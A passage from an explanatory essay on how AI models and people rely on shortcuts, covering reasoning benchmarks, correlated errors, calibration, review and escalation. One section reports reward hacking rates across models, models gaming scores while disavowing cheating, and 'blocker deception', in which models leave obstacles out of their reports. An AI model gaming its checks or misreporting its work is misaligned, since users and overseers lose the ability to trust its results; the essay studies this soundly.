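| Any complete clause or phrase | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would have given 50 per cent in every cell. Three other models scored between 1 and 11 per cent where the rules were wrong.

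Difficulty alone doesn't explain BERT's errors. People recruited online got 75 per cent of the sentences right where the correct answer was "yes" and 77 per cent where it was "no", so their mistakes didn't follow the rules. BERT also had the necessary grammar, since earlier research had found that it could tell subjects from objects. Yet it always accepted "The lawyer called the judge" as following from "The judge called the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, which did little to train BERT to use that ability.

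### Sentence patterns, familiar riddles and answer formats

Researchers have found similar habits in language models much larger than BERT. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models answer from the grammatical pattern of a sentence. They trained an open model, OLMo-2, on about 21,600 facts, using one pattern for facts about countries, another for facts about musical or literary genres, and so on. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94 per cent of the facts correctly in the usual pattern but only 40 per cent in a pattern from another subject. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the pattern, the model still gave the trained answer 93 per cent of the time.

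They reported similar falls for models they hadn't trained. When GPT-4o had to judge whether a message was positive or negative, its accuracy was 69 per cent with reworded versions of familiar instructions and 36 per cent with reworded versions of unfamiliar ones. The researchers didn't know what GPT-4o had trained on, so they counted an instruction as familiar if GPT-4o had already answered correctly with it. This makes the evidence weaker, because rewording an instruction that works is likely to give better results than rewording one that doesn't.

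Familiar wording can mislead a model even when the question is easy. In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. In their version of this one, the cowboy rides out on Monday, which is explained by counting the days. They gave both versions of the riddles to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

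| | Real riddles | Versions without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. The models also seemed to be recalling answers, since some could continue a riddle almost word for word from its first 40 per cent. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and fail on the altered version.

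Nearly everything written like a riddle contains a trick, so it is sensible for the models to expect one. Fascendini and colleagues rightly reply that the models still aren't checking what the question requires. They are using a shortcut that suits their training data. A more practical objection to the finding is that the models answered without extended reasoning, which might have caught many of the errors.

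In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested models that included reasoning models of the time, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. They made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles that made them trivially easy, and models that solved the originals often failed on the easy versions. In one puzzle, whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. If they start as 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon, they can never all match. With 15 purple and 15 yellow they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. Every model did better when the researchers rewrote the easy puzzles in an unfamiliar setting, such as football fans changing teams. This suggests that the models could do the reasoning but the familiar wording interfered with it.

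In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 68 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which a clinician confirmed was then correct. Accuracy fell from 93 to 84 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96 to 79 per cent for o3-mini, both of which are reasoning models. It fell by 26 to 38 percentage points for the four models that weren't built for reasoning, and Llama-3.3-70B ended at 43 per cent. Some of this loss may have nothing to do with shortcuts. Recognising a right answer is easier than ruling out every wrong one, so the new questions may be harder.

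### What has improved and what hasn't

Changes in wording and format now affect the strongest models less. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study of school maths problems, found that adding one irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reuses the 100 problems behind that study and reports that stronger models largely handle such changes. They still tend to answer questions that rest on an impossible premise instead of pointing out the problem.

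The improvement is uneven across models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) presents competition maths problems in 13 altered forms. On average, accuracy fell by 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47 and 53 per cent for two smaller open models and 52 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores under normal conditions don't reveal such differences. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), which tests AI agents on office work, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same score under normal conditions, but Qwen's score fell almost three times as much when the conditions changed.

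Models also still miss unstated requirements. In February 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answered "walk", although the car has to be there. *BrainBench* (2026) attributes this to a learned pattern, since walking usually makes sense for short trips. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models at different distances. Six favoured walking at 100 metres and did not switch to driving until somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car made driving somewhat more likely at every distance, but the answer still depended mostly on the distance.

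A model that answers "drive" may not have taken the car into account either. It may just favor the cautious option. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. The table shows how often some of the ten models, and the people who checked the questions, chose the option that meets the requirement.

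| | When the requirement applies | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

The best models now catch most hidden requirements, but they also act on requirements that don't exist. The original weakness persists when an object has to be brought along. The ten models met that requirement 73 per cent of the time, compared with at least 92 per cent for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time. The researchers kept only questions on which people mostly agreed, which inflates the scores for people.

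A model can recognise a problem with a request and still go along with it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that combine an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with numbers that prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, rejected the plan 54.8 per cent of the time. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along with the plan in 44 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues selected requests that made a model fail, so the failure rates are much higher than they would be in everyday use.

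### Supplying the cue without the substance

A cue can also fail because someone knows an agent relies on it and supplies it on purpose. Geirhos and colleagues imagine two history students. Alice tries to understand Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob learns the chapter by rote. The exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had. Bob gets the better grade without understanding the campaigns, because the examiner treats recall of facts as a sign of understanding.

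A cue becomes less reliable as more people exploit it. Suppose 60 of 100 students understand a subject, and all 60 remember the facts. If only 4 of the other 40 remember the facts, a student who remembers them is 94 per cent likely to understand the subject (60 ÷ 64). If all 40 learn the facts by rote, the likelihood drops to 60 per cent.

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Researchers found abstract patterns that standard classifiers labelled "guitar" with high certainty. The patterns apparently contained some feature, perhaps the strings or the curve of the body, that had identified guitars in training. A classifier that is highly accurate on ordinary photographs can still be fooled this way, because someone trying to fool it chooses the picture and can keep trying until one works.

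A cue is harder to exploit if faking it takes about as much effort as acquiring the quality it indicates. Essay questions discourage rote learning because it is difficult to write a good essay about Hannibal without understanding his campaigns. Essays also take longer to mark, so the examiner loses some of the time that the shortcut saved.

### Why many agents make the same mistake

When many agents share a shortcut, their mistakes coincide. Suppose 1,000 offices each use a different method that is right 95 per cent of the time. On a typical day, about 50 of them make a mistake. If they all rely on the same cue, and it fails for all of them one day in 20, all 1,000 make a mistake that day and none does on the other 19. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a supplier or hospital that could cope with 50 in a day may not cope with 1,000.

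Taking a vote among several agents also helps less when they make the same mistakes. If 15 agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99.6 per cent of the time. If they all use the same cue and so make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so a user who saw most of the models agree would have had little warning that the answer was wrong.

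Models from different companies share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. More accurate models tended to agree more when they were wrong, so better models may not solve the problem. Shared shortcuts are only one possible cause. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a few confident errors common to GPT-4.1 and Claude models, and notes that the models may have learned the same false beliefs or the questions may be faulty.

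### Making agents less dependent on one cue

The most direct remedy is to train on examples in which the cue fails. McCoy and colleagues enlarged the training set by about 8 per cent, adding 30,000 sentence pairs like those in HANS. BERT then answered nearly all of the HANS examples correctly, and its score on the ordinary test stayed at 84 per cent.

The benefit only partly carried over to other kinds of sentences. On a separate set of comparisons between people or animals, BERT's accuracy where the overlap rule is wrong rose from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones. The added examples could also create a new shortcut. In one version, they included many passive sentences for which the answer was "no" and none for which it was "yes". After this training, BERT rejected every correct conclusion from a passive sentence, such as "The tourists supported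 the authors" from "The authors were supported by the tourists", although it had previously accepted them all.

McCoy and colleagues also knew which shortcut to train against, whereas *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches the training data for unknown shortcuts and then counters them. With this method, BERT's accuracy on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule is wrong rose from 9.5 to 54.3 per cent, and its ordinary score fell by less than one point. The higher accuracy is still close to guessing, and the result varied widely over three training runs.

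Tests in which the cue fails can keep a developer from trusting a model too much, though they don't correct the model. They work best as pairs of questions, one with whatever should change the answer and one without it. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of ten models when they counted only questions with a hidden requirement, but fourth when they scored both questions in each pair. Pairs can also show that an apparent fix doesn't work. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score on an earlier set of questions from 66 to 75 per cent. On the paired questions, the same instruction mostly led it to infer requirements that weren't there. Only one of twelve combinations of model and instruction reliably improved scores, by about 4 points. These tests are limited to cues that their designers already suspect.

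Relying on several cues protects an agent even if nobody has predicted which one will fail. Suppose the company's program uses the file name, the date and the author, and follows the majority. If each cue is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.3 per cent of the time. If the file name becomes useless, accuracy falls to 95 per cent, whereas a program that used only the file name would fall to 50 per cent. But if someone reorganises the archive and all three cues become useless, the accuracy of the three-cue program also falls to 50 per cent.

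The arithmetic is sound, but cues that fail separately can be hard to find, as the votes between language models show. Another model may add little new evidence if it learned from similar text. Opening the file or asking the manager is more likely to help. Independent cues also give a warning when one stops working. In the example, the three cues disagree about 14 per cent of the time at first and about 55 per cent once the file name is useless. The company could notice that increase without knowing the right answer to any request.

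## Judging whether an answer is good enough

An agent that stops at the first satisfactory answer has to recognise when it has one. It usually can't compare its answer with the truth, so it relies on signs, such as how easily the answer came to mind, whether a second attempt gives the same result, or whether the work passes a test. Each of these is a shortcut too. When one fails, the agent stops too early and has no reason to think anything is wrong.

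### The feeling of rightness

For *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), the psychologist Shane Frederick gave three short puzzles to 3,428 people, most of them students. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The mistake may come from attribute substitution, since subtracting $1 from $1.10 leaves 10 cents. Adding the two prices would reveal the error, yet a third of the participants got all three puzzles wrong. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92 per cent of people would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 per cent.

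In experiments published in 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues studied what makes people stop at the first answer that comes to mind. Participants gave that answer, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to reconsider. The weaker this feeling of rightness, the longer they reconsidered and the more often they changed their answer. The feeling was stronger for answers that had come quickly, but it didn't reliably indicate whether they were correct. People therefore seem to stop when an answer feels right enough, and that feeling depends partly on how easily the answer came to mind.

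How easily an answer comes to mind can be a sensible sign that it is right, because people tend to recall well-known facts quickly. Asher Koriat found in 2008 that the value of this sign depends on the question. More confident people are more often right on general-knowledge questions that most people answer correctly, but more often wrong on those that most people get wrong. Confidence seems to depend on how common an answer is, and common answers are usually true.

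People who make the bat-and-ball mistake sometimes have doubts about their answer. In 2013 Wim De Neys and colleagues compared the puzzle with a version that states the price of one item, so that simple subtraction gives the right answer. People who got the original wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easy version, though still fairly confident. De Neys concludes that people often sense a conflict that they don't resolve. The original is also harder to read, so the result is better evidence that people have doubts than of what causes them.

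Doubt doesn't always lead to a better answer. In 2023 Andrew Meyer and Frederick reported 59 studies, most of them on the bat-and-ball problem, with more than 72,000 participants in total. Many people kept the wrong answer after further thought, even when the researchers showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Doubt may be more useful for picking out answers that somebody else should check.

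### Stopping after the first finding

Doctors can also stop too soon. In 2005 Mark Graber and colleagues examined 100 cases of diagnostic error in internal medicine. The most common mental error was premature closure, in which a doctor reaches a first diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. Because every case was an error, the study can't show how often doctors stop just as early and are right. If they are usually right, stopping early may still be a good habit for routine complaints.

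Kevin Berbaum and colleagues tested a similar problem in radiologists in 1990. The radiologists read chest X-rays that contained real abnormalities, both with and without an added simulated nodule. They were worse at detecting the real abnormalities when the nodule was present. Because the same X-rays appeared in both conditions, differences in difficulty between X-rays can't explain the result.

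Researchers named the effect "satisfaction of search" because they thought finding one abnormality made a radiologist stop looking. Later studies found that radiologists often continue searching and still miss the second abnormality, sometimes after looking straight at it. Some psychologists now prefer the neutral term "subsequent search misses". A rule requiring a second search would help if radiologists stopped too soon, but a second reader is likely to help more if they look at the abnormality without recognising it.

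The value of a second search also depends on how often there is something left to find. Suppose 5 per cent of X-rays with one abnormality contain another, and a second search would find it 80 per cent of the time. The search then prevents a miss in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 per cent of these X-rays. If it takes 1 unit of effort, it is worthwhile whenever preventing a miss is worth more than 25 units of effort.

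### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident an agent is and how often it is right. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of the answers with 95 per cent confidence, and 48 of these (80 per cent) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60 per cent confidence, and 24 of these (60 per cent) are right. The assistant is well calibrated on the second group but overconfident by 15 percentage points on the first. A common measure of the overall mismatch is

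calibration error = Σ over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |confidence − accuracy|

which here is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

Overconfidence leads an agent to skip checks that it should make. Suppose a mistake wastes ten times as much time as a check takes. An agent that is 95 per cent confident in its answer will skip the check, even though it should check if its true accuracy is only 80 per cent.

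Useful confidence levels have to be well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This assistant is right 72 per cent of the time overall, so it could achieve a calibration error of zero by giving every answer a confidence of 72 per cent. But it would have no way to choose which answers to check.

Training can make a language model's calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives a calibration error of 0.7 percentage points on a set of multiple-choice exam questions before the training that turned the model into an assistant, and 7.4 points afterwards. Overconfidence was far greater on *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions, where leading models of the time had calibration errors of 70 percentage points or more. The exam included only questions that leading models had got wrong, so these figures are a poor guide to calibration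 on ordinary questions. All these models are now old, and the size of the error may have changed, but the comparison still shows that good calibration on one set of questions doesn't guarantee it on another.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that models hallucinate partly because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly would therefore average 0.2 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, guessing would be worthwhile only when the chance of being right, p, was above 75 per cent, because p − 3 × (1 − p) must be above zero.

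### Agreement among repeated answers

An agent can also answer a question several times and treat agreement as a sign of quality. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested this in *Nature* in 2024. They sampled several answers from a model, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups. Given one right answer and one wrong one, this measure would identify the wrong one about 79 per cent of the time. They designed it to detect answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and they caution that it won't detect mistakes a model makes consistently.

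Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with four options. It has learned the right answer to 80 of them and gives it 90 per cent of the time. It has learned a wrong answer to another 10 and gives that equally often. On the last 10, it picks an option at random. A single answer is right about 75 per cent of the time. If the model answers every question five times, all five answers agree on about 53 questions, and about 89 per cent of those unanimous answers are right.

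Nearly all the remaining errors come from the false beliefs. If the model answers each question ten times, its answers are unanimous on only about 31 questions, and it is still right on about 89 per cent of those. More repetition therefore takes more computation without making a unanimous answer more trustworthy. Agreement among the model's answers has the same weakness as the confidence Koriat measured, because both rise with how common an answer is.

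### Judging one's own work

Agents have even less information for judging their answers when the work has no single right answer, such as writing a research article. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standard it expects of its employees. In the October round, six models were given 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the leaders scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

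The next round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

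That preference makes reliance on first attempts harder to fix. Suppose an agent writes two drafts and submits one, and each draft independently has a 60 per cent chance of being good. If the agent always recognised the better draft, it would submit a good one 84 per cent of the time. If it picked correctly in only three-quarters of the cases where one draft was good and the other bad, the figure would be 72 per cent. If it chose at random, the figure would be 60 per cent, the same as if it had written only one draft. Hong's findings come from one organisation's tasks, and a model that overrates its work compared with a person's may still rank its own drafts correctly. But the findings give developers good reason to test a model's judgement before relying on it for review.

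Mistakes may also get harder to see as models improve. AA-Briefcase is a benchmark of long office projects with thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. A reviewer who checks only the obvious requirements would pass much of their work. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, which has since been replaced, met every criterion on just 3 per cent of tasks.

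### When a test stands in for the task

People often measure quality by a substitute that is easier to check. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to compare 50 figures in a report with their sources and tick off each one. At two minutes per comparison, the job takes 100 minutes, but ticking every box without comparing anything takes one minute. If the manager looks only at the ticks, the fastest way to satisfy her is to skip the comparisons. Economists and others call this problem Goodhart's law, often stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

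AI researchers usually call this reward hacking. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests AI models, defines it as exploiting weaknesses in an objective, or in the criteria for judging it, to get a favourable result without completing the intended task. The company notes that models often learn to do this in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check.

The rates differ widely between models. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1 per cent, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were at the high end, with rates of 50.9 and 62.8 per cent, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

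Gray Swan argues that even low rates matter, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. An agent that takes each of 100 independent opportunities with a probability of 0.8 per cent has a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one. At 4.1 per cent, the chance is 98 per cent. Opportunities in ordinary work may be less tempting than those in a test, so the true figures could be much lower.

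The rates also depend on the test. In October, the lowest rate on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was 11 per cent, for Claude Opus 5.5. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* puts the next lowest at 39 per cent and Grok at 78. Definitions vary too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes skipped verification steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes beyond the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its rates as lower bounds, because the program that looks for cheating may miss some cases.

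Work can also get a high rating from a grader without breaking any rule. In Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentator complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one person's impression, but it is compatible with the model's low rate of reward hacking.

Reward hacking differs from the bat-and-ball mistake because the agent may know that its work falls short. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited the scoring of their tasks even though they showed they understood what users wanted and disavowed cheating when asked. Judging quality better wouldn't have helped those models, since they already had the relevant information.

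An agent can also leave a known problem out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, on two tests, the new models failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". This is a serious fault because a user who doesn't know about the missing file can't tell that the result needs checking.

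### What the safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to check more when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose the assistant ticked all 50 figures without checking them, and five are wrong. If the manager spends ten minutes rechecking five at random, she has a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Rechecking ten takes twenty minutes and raises the chance to 69 per cent. That may be enough for a newsletter, but for a table of drug doses she should recheck all 50. The case for this safeguard is mostly arithmetic, and it works only if whoever decides how much to check knows how much harm an error could do.

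Independent review takes more effort, because somebody has to redo at least part of the work. It helps less when the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the author. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, 2 per cent of answers remain wrong. A reviewer who shares most of the author's false beliefs might catch only 30 per cent of the errors, which leaves 7 per cent of answers wrong. A second copy of the same model takes little effort to use, but the evidence on shared errors and on models' preference for their own work suggests that it will often miss the errors the first copy made. Review by a person or a test against outside facts takes longer but is more likely to catch them.

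Asking an agent to state what it skipped or assumed takes very little effort. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI advises developers to have the model make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and check with the user before doing anything irreversible. OpenAI reports that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the number of obstacles the agent failed to mention. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating too. But an agent can disclose only the gaps it has noticed, so asking wouldn't reveal the details missed in the AA-Briefcase projects.

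### Handing over the hard cases

An agent can also answer easy questions quickly and pass hard ones to something slower, such as a person, a stronger model or a longer analysis. Some of the best evidence for this comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, a program scored one group's scans for risk. One radiologist read most of these scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, with 44 per cent less reading. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the scans differently.

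To decide which cases to hand over, an agent can use a confidence threshold. If the slow method is right with probability s and takes c units of effort, and a mistake loses L units, handing over a case is worthwhile when the fast method's accuracy a satisfies

a < s − c ÷ L

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 requests to answer. A fast method takes 1 unit of effort per request. A slow one takes 10 and is right 98 per cent of the time.

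| Assistant's confidence | Requests | Fast method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 700 | 97% |
| 70% to 90% | 200 | 80% |
| Below 70% | 100 | 50% |

If a mistake loses 50 units, the formula gives a limit of 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78, or 78 per cent, so the assistant should hand over only the last group. If a mistake loses 100 units, the limit rises to 88 per cent, and the assistant should hand over the middle group as well. The next table shows the total losses, including effort.

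| Requests handed over | Mistakes | Total if a mistake loses 50 | Total if a mistake loses 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 111 | 6,550 | 12,100 |
| Confidence below 70% | 63 | 5,150 | 8,300 |
| Confidence below 90% | 27 | 5,350 | 6,700 |
| All, without trying the fast method | 20 | 11,000 | 12,000 |

The calculation assumes that the slow method works equally well on every group. But the audit of when reasoning models should continue or stop showed that more analysis can't always repair an answer that is likely to be wrong. If a mistake loses 50 units and the slow method solved only 60 per cent of the hardest requests, handing those requests over would gain 0.1 × 50 = 5 units per request but use 10, so it would no longer be worthwhile.

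Overconfidence is harder to deal with. Suppose conditions change, and the assistant now reports more than 90 per cent confidence on 60 of the 100 hardest requests, though it is still right on only half of them. With the threshold at 70 per cent, it no longer hands these over, and mistakes rise from 63 to about 92. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent wouldn't catch them either.

The manager can detect the change by also sending a random 5 per cent of the high-confidence answers to the slow method. This adds 38 checks, or 380 units of effort, per batch of 1,000 requests. Before the change, 3 per cent of high-confidence answers were wrong, and now 6.7 per cent are. In one batch, the checks would find two or three errors on average instead of about one, a difference that could easily be chance. After ten batches, the manager would expect about 25 errors instead of 11, which is a clear sign that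 the assistant's confidence is no longer reliable.
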